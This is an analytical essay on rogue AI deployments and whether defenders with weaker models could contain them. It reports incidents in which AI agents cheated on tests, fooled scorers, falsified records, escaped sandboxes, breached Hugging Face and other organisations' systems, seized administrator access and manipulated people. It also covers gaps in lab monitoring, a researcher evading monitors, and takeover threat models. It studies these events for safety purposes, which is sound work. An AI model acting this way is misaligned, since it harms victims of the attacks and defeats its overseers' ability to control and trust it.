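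Evidence of motive came mostly from cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. 80,000 Hours explains that this could lead to a rogue deployment because agents usually have limited computing power, and one that took more would be more likely to complete its task. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

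The agents also had opportunities, because they often inherit all the permissions of the employee who starts them. But Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's parameters, which makes it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Real agents would have found this much harder, because they plan in a chain of thought that the company can read. METR judged that monitors with access to Rein's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Rein expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most.

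METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. So a rogue system could plausibly have started inside a lab in early 2026, but a lab that went looking for it could probably have dealt with it without outside help. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

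METR describes several limits of its study. Any company could withdraw until it approved its private details, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. The four named companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report.

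These limits are more likely to have made the labs look too safe than too dangerous. They therefore give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible, but some reason to be cautious about the reassuring half of the conclusion. That half is also more likely to be out of date, because Anthropic alone has finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 since the study ended.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published one by early December. Its later work has been narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

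### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two months after METR published its findings, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents got online and set up a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up work.

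OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

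| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, but does not grasp the wider problem |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion, discloses it without knowing whose model is responsible |
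| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model the company used to sort through security data for signs of trouble flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it within five days of the break-in. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible, and by then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

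Hugging Face also used AI to find out what had happened, using GLM-5.2 after safeguards blocked its first choices. Its agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

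The breach supports the fourth premise, since most of the attacking agents used an unreleased model and ran on a lab's own computers. But it doesn't show that the attack required a model far more capable than any the public had. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available on 9 July, two days before the break-in. Sol agents also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. Wijk and colleagues call the unreleased model "highly persistent", and believe the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability was likely to achieve. The agents' persistence and large numbers may have mattered more than a lead in capability.

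Wijk and colleagues had far too many records for three people to read in six days on site, so they gave most of the work to agents running on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The Sol agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Outside defenders would have the same trouble trusting their tools if the best one available were closely related to the rogue system.

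### Cheating on a test or seeking power

The agents in the Hugging Face breach fit the definition of a rogue system, because they acted against OpenAI's wishes and outside its control. But they were trying to pass a test, not to take power. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They misunderstood the scorer. Many already had answers that would have passed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

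An agent with this motive has no reason to keep going once it has a passing score. A system seeking power would have to keep running after the test, keep control of computers and hide from the people who could shut it down. The agents did look for ways to falsify records of what they had done, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. Their activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply when many of their runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

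A system that wanted power would therefore be harder to catch than these agents were. It might behave well until it had a good chance of success, so it could already be difficult to remove by the time it visibly misbehaved.

Still, cheating can turn into something that looks like a search for power. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The breach is strong evidence that agents can have the means and opportunity to act outside a lab's control, but weak evidence that they want to remain outside it.

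OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Labs often remove such protections during tests to find out what a model can do, so this kind of failure is more likely in testing than when staff use a model for ordinary work.

OpenAI had other incidents besides the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes one disclosed a day earlier, in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Fortune reported that the same model attacked Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this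 for months before disclosing it. Moody also objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word makes them sound human and obscures more important issues.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations across six runs. These runs took place in test environments belonging to an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

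A different model caused each incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The third, an internal research model, stopped on its own when it recognised that its target was real.

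| Model | Status on 30 July 2026 | Behaviour when its targets seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | public | continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | limited release (the public had the same model, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5) | decided it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | unreleased | stopped |

The earliest incidents date to April, so a model that was public by July may have been unreleased when it did the damage. But these cases fit the fourth premise less well than the Hugging Face breach does. The unreleased model behaved best of the three, although Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so none of the attacks needed an especially strong model. Anthropic also saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

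Anthropic initially thought the incidents were more an operational failure than an alignment failure, but a month later it described them as both. In its August follow-up, it named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Axios reported that when the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

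Outside defences had mixed success. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. But the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious software automatically removed it after about an hour.

### Starting points outside the lab

Outside testers are another possible starting point, because they may run a powerful model with fewer safeguards than customers get. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moody recounts that agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to stricter practices.

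For the wider argument, whether the model is unreleased matters more than whether it starts inside a lab. Outside defenders are in much the same position whether an unreleased model escapes from the lab, escapes from a tester or is stolen. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that a leak involving Mythos in April showed that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect dangerous abilities.

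A rogue system could also start from a released model. Many more people use a model after release, and in more varied ways, so they are more likely to trigger a rare fault. Suppose a model goes wrong at random in one session in 10 million. If staff run a million sessions before release, they have only about a one in ten chance of seeing the fault. If the public then runs 100 million sessions, it should appear about ten times. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that rare faults, unlike common ones, are more likely to be seen first by customers than by labs. Anthropic could not rule out an even harder case, in which a misaligned model avoids any noticeable misbehaviour for many months after its public release.

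Outsiders would be better able to defend against a released model than the fourth premise assumes. They could run the same model themselves, subject to its safeguards, and the lab would probably have a stronger one. But they might have to deal with many copies at once, working for different customers.

Open-weight models are the easiest starting point for someone who wants to set an AI system loose. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can switch it off. According to Transformer, DeepSeek estimated in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to its agents'. Defenders with access to the newest public models would have a lead over a rogue system of this kind. The hope that many AI systems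 can restrain a rogue one is therefore most plausible when the rogue system starts from an open-weight model.

### How closely labs watch their models

A rogue system is also most likely to be monitored inside a lab. The company can read the model's reasoning, search its logs and cut off its computing power. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model's parameters, which it could not have done if strangers had already downloaded them. If a lab catches a rogue system early, outside defenders never have to face it.

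In the summer of 2026, the labs' monitoring had large gaps. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed its agents' attacks while they were happening. Anthropic admits that its efforts to improve monitoring and containment had not covered tests, especially those run by outside companies. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* describes a later exercise in which METR looked for weaknesses at OpenAI. METR estimated that the monitoring system covered only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The rest may be mostly harmless, but an agent trying to avoid detection would have reason to look for ways to operate outside the system's coverage.

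Both companies have since tightened their controls. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at Sol's level or above can use tools. If one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic has built a system that blocks attempts to escape its test environments and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

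Better monitoring inside labs means that fewer rogue systems get out, so a smaller share of those that outside defenders face come from labs. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 rogue systems start from unreleased models inside labs, and the labs stop 95% of those. Then 4.5 get out, compared with the ten that started elsewhere, so about 31% of the rogue systems that outsiders face come from a lab. If the labs stop only half, 45 get out, and the share rises to about 82%. The fourth premise could therefore be right about where rogue systems start even if most of those that outside defenders have to fight started elsewhere. The few that did get out of a well-monitored lab would probably be unusually dangerous, because they would have evaded people who could read their reasoning and switch them off.

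## Whether the stronger model would win

The fifth premise is that the capability gap between a rogue system and the defenders' systems largely decides which side wins. How much a gap matters depends on the contest. At noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw with a competent one, but at chess a much better program wins nearly every game. A rogue system trying to stay free, gain resources or harm people would have to succeed at many tasks, and extra ability would help far more with some than with others.

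### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the hope of safety in numbers more precise. He imagined a misaligned AI controlling 1% of the world's resources, while people control the other 99% with the help of AI that does what they want. Those people can be thought of as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AI, each should end up with as much influence as it does, leaving people with about 99% in the long run. Christiano called this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, meaning that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one that works about as well.

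The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players can make the same moves.

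An internal lead breaks that symmetry. If a strategy relies on an exploit that only the unreleased model can build, defenders can't copy it, even if they see exactly what the rogue system is doing. They may also fail to recognise a good strategy, because a more capable system's plan can look pointless to people who don't understand it. Christiano expected people to have advice from AI that knew everything the misaligned system knew about which resources would be useful. Outside defenders with older models would not have that advice.

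Losing parity doesn't mean losing the contest at once, however. Suppose the rogue system starts with 1% of the world's resources and doubles them every three months, while everyone else's double every six. After t months, the ratio of its resources to theirs is

R(t) = (1/99) × 2^(t/3 − t/6) = (1/99) × 2^(t/6)

The rogue system matches everyone else's combined resources after about 40 months. If its advantage lasts only 3.5 months, because the defenders then get an equivalent model, it ends up with about 1.5% of the total. To catch up within 3.5 months, it would have to double its resources relative to everyone else's about every 16 days.

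The fifth premise therefore requires either extraordinarily fast growth or a way to win without first gathering most of the world's resources. An engineered plague might be one. The defenders could not save themselves by copying the attack, because an AI system does not need the clean air, food and working hospitals that people need.

### When a short lead is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might never use the advantage, or might try and fail.

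Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often doubt this, because other projects would be close behind and could unite against the leader. Starting from Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over.

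The historical evidence includes iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo also uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means a roughly 90% chance of winning, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had such a lead over the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead could be decisive in the industrial era, a three-year lead could be decisive when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster.

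By this estimate, the fifteen-week lag for Mythos-class models would equal about 29 years of industrial progress at the fastest speed and about three years at the slowest. The lag is therefore close to decisive only at the very top of Christiano's range. The historical comparison may also overstate what a better model can do. Germany in 1939 had tanks, aircraft and trained soldiers, whereas a rogue AI with a lead of a few months would still need to build or seize the means to carry out its better ideas.

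Kokotajlo also explains how a project could keep its lead. In the post's simple model, every project can use public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The leader makes discoveries slightly faster, so its store of secrets grows faster than any other project's, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. Spies may not close the gap quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

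A later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew part of this argument. Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars speed up on a slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which also speed up its rivals, its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, but no longer thought a project could easily keep one while everyone else sped up too.

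The correction applies to a lab's lead over its competitors, but much less to its lead over its customers, which the lab controls by deciding when to release a model. If it always waits 3.5 months, faster progress leaves customers further behind in capability.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI system's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. He said the worst case is a sudden leap that helps its discoverer find all the other leaps first. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed is a mild form of faster-than-exponential growth and does not suggest a sudden leap.

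### Rival labs' unreleased models

Other frontier labs also have unreleased models, which are much closer to a rogue system's level than the models available to the public. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In February 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released within two weeks of one another scored within one point of each other on the index.

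The index gives a rough idea of how soon another lab matched Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the comparable public model, scored 161.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and came out on 23 April, about eight weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. OpenAI was therefore at most about eight weeks behind Anthropic in general ability, and probably less, since its staff must have had the model before the public did. Defenders willing to switch to another developer's model waited about eight weeks rather than fifteen.

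The lead in hacking lasted longer, but other developers caught up there too. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of two models on a test of exploits against part of the Chrome browser. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

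These figures cover only models that someone outside the lab could test, so one lab may privately be well ahead of the others. Rival labs could also fail to check a rogue system if they learn of its attack too late, because someone there has to assign a model to fight it. In July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Researchers disagree about how large a lead rivals could tolerate. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said that six months would probably be too much, but he was more hopeful about a world in which several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during very rapid progress. The public record since GPT-4 roughly fits that condition. But Kokotajlo also expected that any company that took the time to align its AI properly would fall more than three months behind. The researcher Tom Davidson replied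 that a rogue AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders six months behind could still respond.

Davidson's reply is convincing for a takeover that depends on factories and robots, because people would see them being built, but less convincing for an attack that takes only days. The two would probably agree about many specific plans and differ mainly on whether a much smarter system could find a quick one.

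Rivals offer no protection if their systems share the flaw that made the first one go rogue. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, worried that several misaligned superintelligences would unite against people and share the gains. Davidson thought that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward. People could back such an offer with courts and contracts, while AI systems planning to break the law would have trouble trusting one another's promises. Finnveden still thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. If the AI systems were capable enough, people might also be unable to tell which of their accusations were true.

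Events in 2026 give some evidence that different companies' models share flaws, but little evidence that they would form an alliance. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete cybersecurity tests, so the two companies' training had produced a similar fault. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach refused to take part. If agents from one company disagree about an attack, agents from different companies may not easily unite.

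### More computers, more people and the off switch

Defenders can partly make up for a weaker model by running it more often. Suppose the rogue system's model finds a flaw in half of its attempts and the defenders' model finds it in one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, seven runs of the weaker model are slightly more likely to find the flaw than one run of the stronger model. Repeated runs of the same model tend to fail for the same reason, however, so the number needed is probably higher than seven. More runs do not help if the weaker model cannot find the flaw at all.

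This advantage grows with the defenders' share of the world's computers, which is very large if the rogue system is hiding on a few stolen machines. It shrinks if the rogue system has taken over a large part of a frontier lab's computing power. It is also hard to use against attacks the defenders don't expect, because they would have no reason to run a search for them a thousand times.

Defenders have more people and money too. More than 100 people contributed code to fix the flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). A rogue system would have to hire, persuade or deceive people to get similar help.

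Defenders have the advantage of legal power as long as governments know what is happening. In June, a single order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer. The government didn't need a clever model for this, because the company obeyed. Christiano thought that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't need to fight the government if it could take control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, and that AI might by then control the company. The rogue system would then hold the legal power, roughly as in *AI 2027*.

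Shutting down a machine is the clearest example of a defence that doesn't depend on capability. However intelligent a program is, it stops when the computer it runs on loses power. METR's finding that rogue agents in early 2026 could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down rests largely on this. Shutdown also works equally well against systems with shared flaws, though the AI monitors that alert people when it is needed may not.

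Defenders may struggle to work out what to switch off. A rogue system that runs only on its developer's computers is easy to stop once someone finds it. If it has copied itself to rented servers in a dozen countries, defenders have the much harder task of finding every copy and persuading every operator to act. An operator may hesitate to shut down computers that also run a hospital, and a rogue system could choose to hide on such computers for that reason. A capability gap therefore helps the rogue system mostly before the defenders act, while it is trying to spread unnoticed.

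### Attacks on software that users have not updated

Cybersecurity is the best test of these arguments, because researchers have given stronger and weaker models the same tasks. One common kind of attack begins after a developer publishes a fix for a flaw. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. The time between when a fix is published and when a user installs it is called the patch gap.

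For years, turning a fix into an attack took long enough to give users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such attacks took a month or more to develop. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, measured how much AI shortens this time by testing several Claude models on flaws that already had fixes, 18 in Firefox and 21 in Windows.

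In each test, a model first had to show that it had found the flaw by triggering it and crashing the program. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that gave it control. The table compares Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's staff and partners could use, with Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude model available to the public at the time. The researchers had switched off Opus 4.8's safeguards.

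| Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's script engine | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Crash Windows | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 | 0 |

The two models were fairly close at locating flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. Opus 4.8 came close to taking control of Windows several times but could not combine the steps. If an attacker had Mythos Preview, a defender who used Opus 4.8 to judge which flaws were dangerous would have been wrong about eight of them. Microsoft made a similar mistake without AI. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those.

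More attempts would have closed some of the gap in locating flaws, because much of it was in reliability. When the researchers ran each model 50 times on each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 did so on only one. A defender with enough computing power can make up for an unreliable model by running it more times.

Even so, the stronger model's advantage may not matter much to someone who is slow to update. For the Firefox flaws, the median time from the publication of a fix to its release to users was 19 days. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. A weaker model that took three days would still have had more than two weeks to attack. When attackers are already much faster than users, extra speed gains them little, and defenders gain most by shortening the delay before users get the fix. Mozilla now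 releases its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Large organisations are slower to change. Microsoft's automatic service for updating office computers typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them, and forces a restart only on day 11.

In an October experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each, showing that attackers no longer need a restricted model for some of this work. A rogue AI based on an unreleased model would have no special advantage at a task that anyone can already do for that price.

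The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of spending, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), though the researchers warned that a better model might succeed. If GLM-5.3 is just below the level that Chrome requires, a slightly stronger model could break in where a hundred times the money had not been enough.

### Flaws that only one side can find

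A rogue system that can find flaws nobody else knows about does not need to wait for a published fix. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI will eventually take this advantage away from attackers. Software has a limited number of flaws. Attackers have traditionally done well because they need only one and can spend months of skilled labour looking for it, while defenders have to protect everything. If machines can find every flaw that the best human researchers can, defenders can also find them with little effort and repair them first.

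Mozilla had some evidence for this from the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview. Its engineers had seen no type of flaw that people could find but the model could not. According to Help Net Security, one of the 271 flaws had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20.

Mozilla says that a gap between what machines and people can find favours the attacker. A gap between what unreleased and released models can find would favour a rogue system for the same reason. The drop in cost would help only the side with the better model until the other side caught up. More effort with Opus 4.6 might have uncovered some of the 271 flaws, but a rogue system with Mythos Preview's abilities would have needed only one or two of those that remained.

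Good design can limit the damage. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, so that an attacker who takes over a page still can't control the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes letting the model act as though it had already taken over that process. The model repeatedly tried a method of escape that outside researchers had used successfully in earlier years, but every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to rule it out.

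This defence holds up well against surprise because it was in place before anyone had heard of Mythos Preview. It works even if the defenders lack a good model, or if their model has the same flaws as the attacker's. But it closed only one way out, and Mythos Preview found several others. Each design change of this kind leaves a stronger attacker fewer places to use its strength, but making all such changes would take years. Mozilla already writes some of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common flaws, but says it cannot stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code.

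### Buterin's case for strong defences

Buterin extends this kind of defence to the whole world in his reply to *AI 2027*. In the essay, which Kokotajlo reposted with comments in July 2025, he points out that even in that scenario medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks a civilisation that can do that should also be much harder to kill with a plague.

Buterin's essay estimates how much defensive measures could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Better ventilation and germ-killing lamps might cut transmission by a factor of four. Quick tests, so that infected people know to stay at home, might cut it by a factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, and Buterin's overall range is 10 to 20. He says the measures would stop even measles, for which the usual estimate is that each infected person infects 12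 to 18 others. An epidemic dies out when that number falls below one on average, so a twentyfold reduction would stop measles, but a tenfold reduction would leave it spreading slowly. An engineered disease might spread faster than measles.

Buterin argues that defences could deter a rogue AI without guaranteeing people a clean win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might stop it from trying. The measures also have to survive other kinds of attack, so local authorities must control their own physical security, the rogue AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

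Buterin agrees with Mozilla that defence will have the advantage in hacking in the long run, because developers will use AI to find their software's flaws before releasing it. But he concedes that a bug-finding superintelligence available only to the attacker would find many flaws in the short term. A period of internal use creates this situation if the model goes rogue. On policy, he similarly concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. His essay therefore supports both worrying less about small internal leads and avoiding large ones.

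Buterin thinks people's personal AI would have to be nearly as capable as the AI trying to persuade them in order to resist manipulation. Kokotajlo replies that no such system exists in *AI 2027*, where the only comparable AI belongs to a Chinese company and is also misaligned. The leading American company has absorbed or crushed its competitors by then, so people would have to rely on the same AI systems they need protection from to build their defences.

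These systems could quietly avoid building anything that worked. Kokotajlo expects them to fund many impressive defensive projects but leave out the few that would stop a takeover. Davidson suggests asking the AI for its 50 most promising ideas, asking human experts for theirs, and investigating if the AI has missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. OpenAI doesn't adopt the governance reforms that outside experts would rank highest, and few people treat that as proof of bad intentions. Finnveden thinks the test could work if the whole company took part, because its staff would then have far more power over their AI than outside critics have over OpenAI.

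Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asks why defences don't already arrive in time. His example is that some people have developed delusions through long conversations with chatbots, and nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. Project Glasswing, from the following year, is a partial counterexample, but it found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so early access was not enough to put the defences in place.

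Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology, and that careful preparation could defeat any single plan, including a plague. But he argues that even a country whose power grid and networks resisted every attack would still have to face an army of robots built by the world's largest economies. He prefers to make sure that the most powerful AI systems are trustworthy, just as societies reduce murder by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour.

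Buterin's reply and its critics mostly describe different periods. His defences are plausible against a rogue system that is months ahead while there are still many independent companies and governments. Kokotajlo's objections apply later, when the rogue system's allies already run the economy. An internal lead matters most between these two periods, because a system that stays ahead long enough could use its position to prevent the defences from being built.

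### Where a small gap may decide the outcome

A small capability gap matters little when defenders can try again. A weaker model that misses an intruder one day may catch it the next, and defenders get another chance every day the rogue system stays active. People searching old code for flaws can also try again. A bank that checks every transfer gets repeated chances too, because a thief who gets one payment through must still get the next one through.

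The stronger model has the greatest advantage in tasks that it needs to complete only once, such as breaking into the one system that controls a lab's monitoring, or releasing a disease. Many failed attempts at either may alert the defenders, but a model that can judge in advance which plan will work may need only one attempt. Secrecy adds to this advantage, because the defenders can't use their greater numbers against something they haven't noticed.

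METR's test of evasion strategies showed that models in early 2026 were poor at this kind of judgement. A rogue system at that level would probably give itself away through bad plans, however skilled it was at writing exploits. If an unreleased model learned to judge such plans well a few months before any public model did, outside defenders would spend those months without a comparable system to look for weak points in their defences.

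## What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

A lab can tell outsiders about a model without releasing it any sooner, so secrecy is a separate problem from the lab's internal lead. Between 7 April and 9 June 2026, most defenders could read about Claude Mythos Preview but could not use anything as capable. In the six weeks before 7 April, they were just as far behind, but they had no way of knowing this until a leak in late March.

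### Known and hidden leads

Suppose two labs each have a model that is much better at hacking than any public one, and the two models are equally good. Each lab will release its model 15 weeks after its staff start using it, which is how long the public waited for a Mythos-class model. One lab announces on the first day what its model can do, while the other says nothing until the release.

A hospital needs six weeks to prepare for attacks at this level. It has to install updates faster, replace some old software and separate its medical equipment from its office network, none of which requires the new model. If a rogue system based on the announced model attacks at a random moment in the 15 weeks, there is a 60% chance that the hospital is ready, because it is prepared for the last nine. The chance is zero if the rogue system is based on the secret model.

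More generally, let L be the release lag, K the time before defenders learn of the model and P the time they need to prepare. The chance that they are ready when the attack comes is

(L − K − P) / L

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies this to the real dates for Mythos Preview, again assuming six weeks of preparation.

| When defenders learn of the model | Days after first staff use | Chance that they are ready |
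|---|---|---|
| First day of staff use, 24 February | 0 | 60% |
| Leak, 26 March | 30 | 31% |
| Announcement, 7 April | 42 | 20% |
| Release of a comparable model, 9 June | 105 | 0% |

The formula overstates how useful warnings are, because few hospitals would start preparing on the day they read a press release. A warning also makes no difference to an organisation that needs more than 15 weeks to prepare.

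Knowing about an unreleased model can also help a victim work out what is attacking it. Hugging Face disclosed its July breach without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. A victim who knows which labs are testing strong hacking agents can call them. Otherwise, an attack beyond the ability of any public model looks like the work of a government's hackers, and the victim may not think to ask a lab to shut down its agents.

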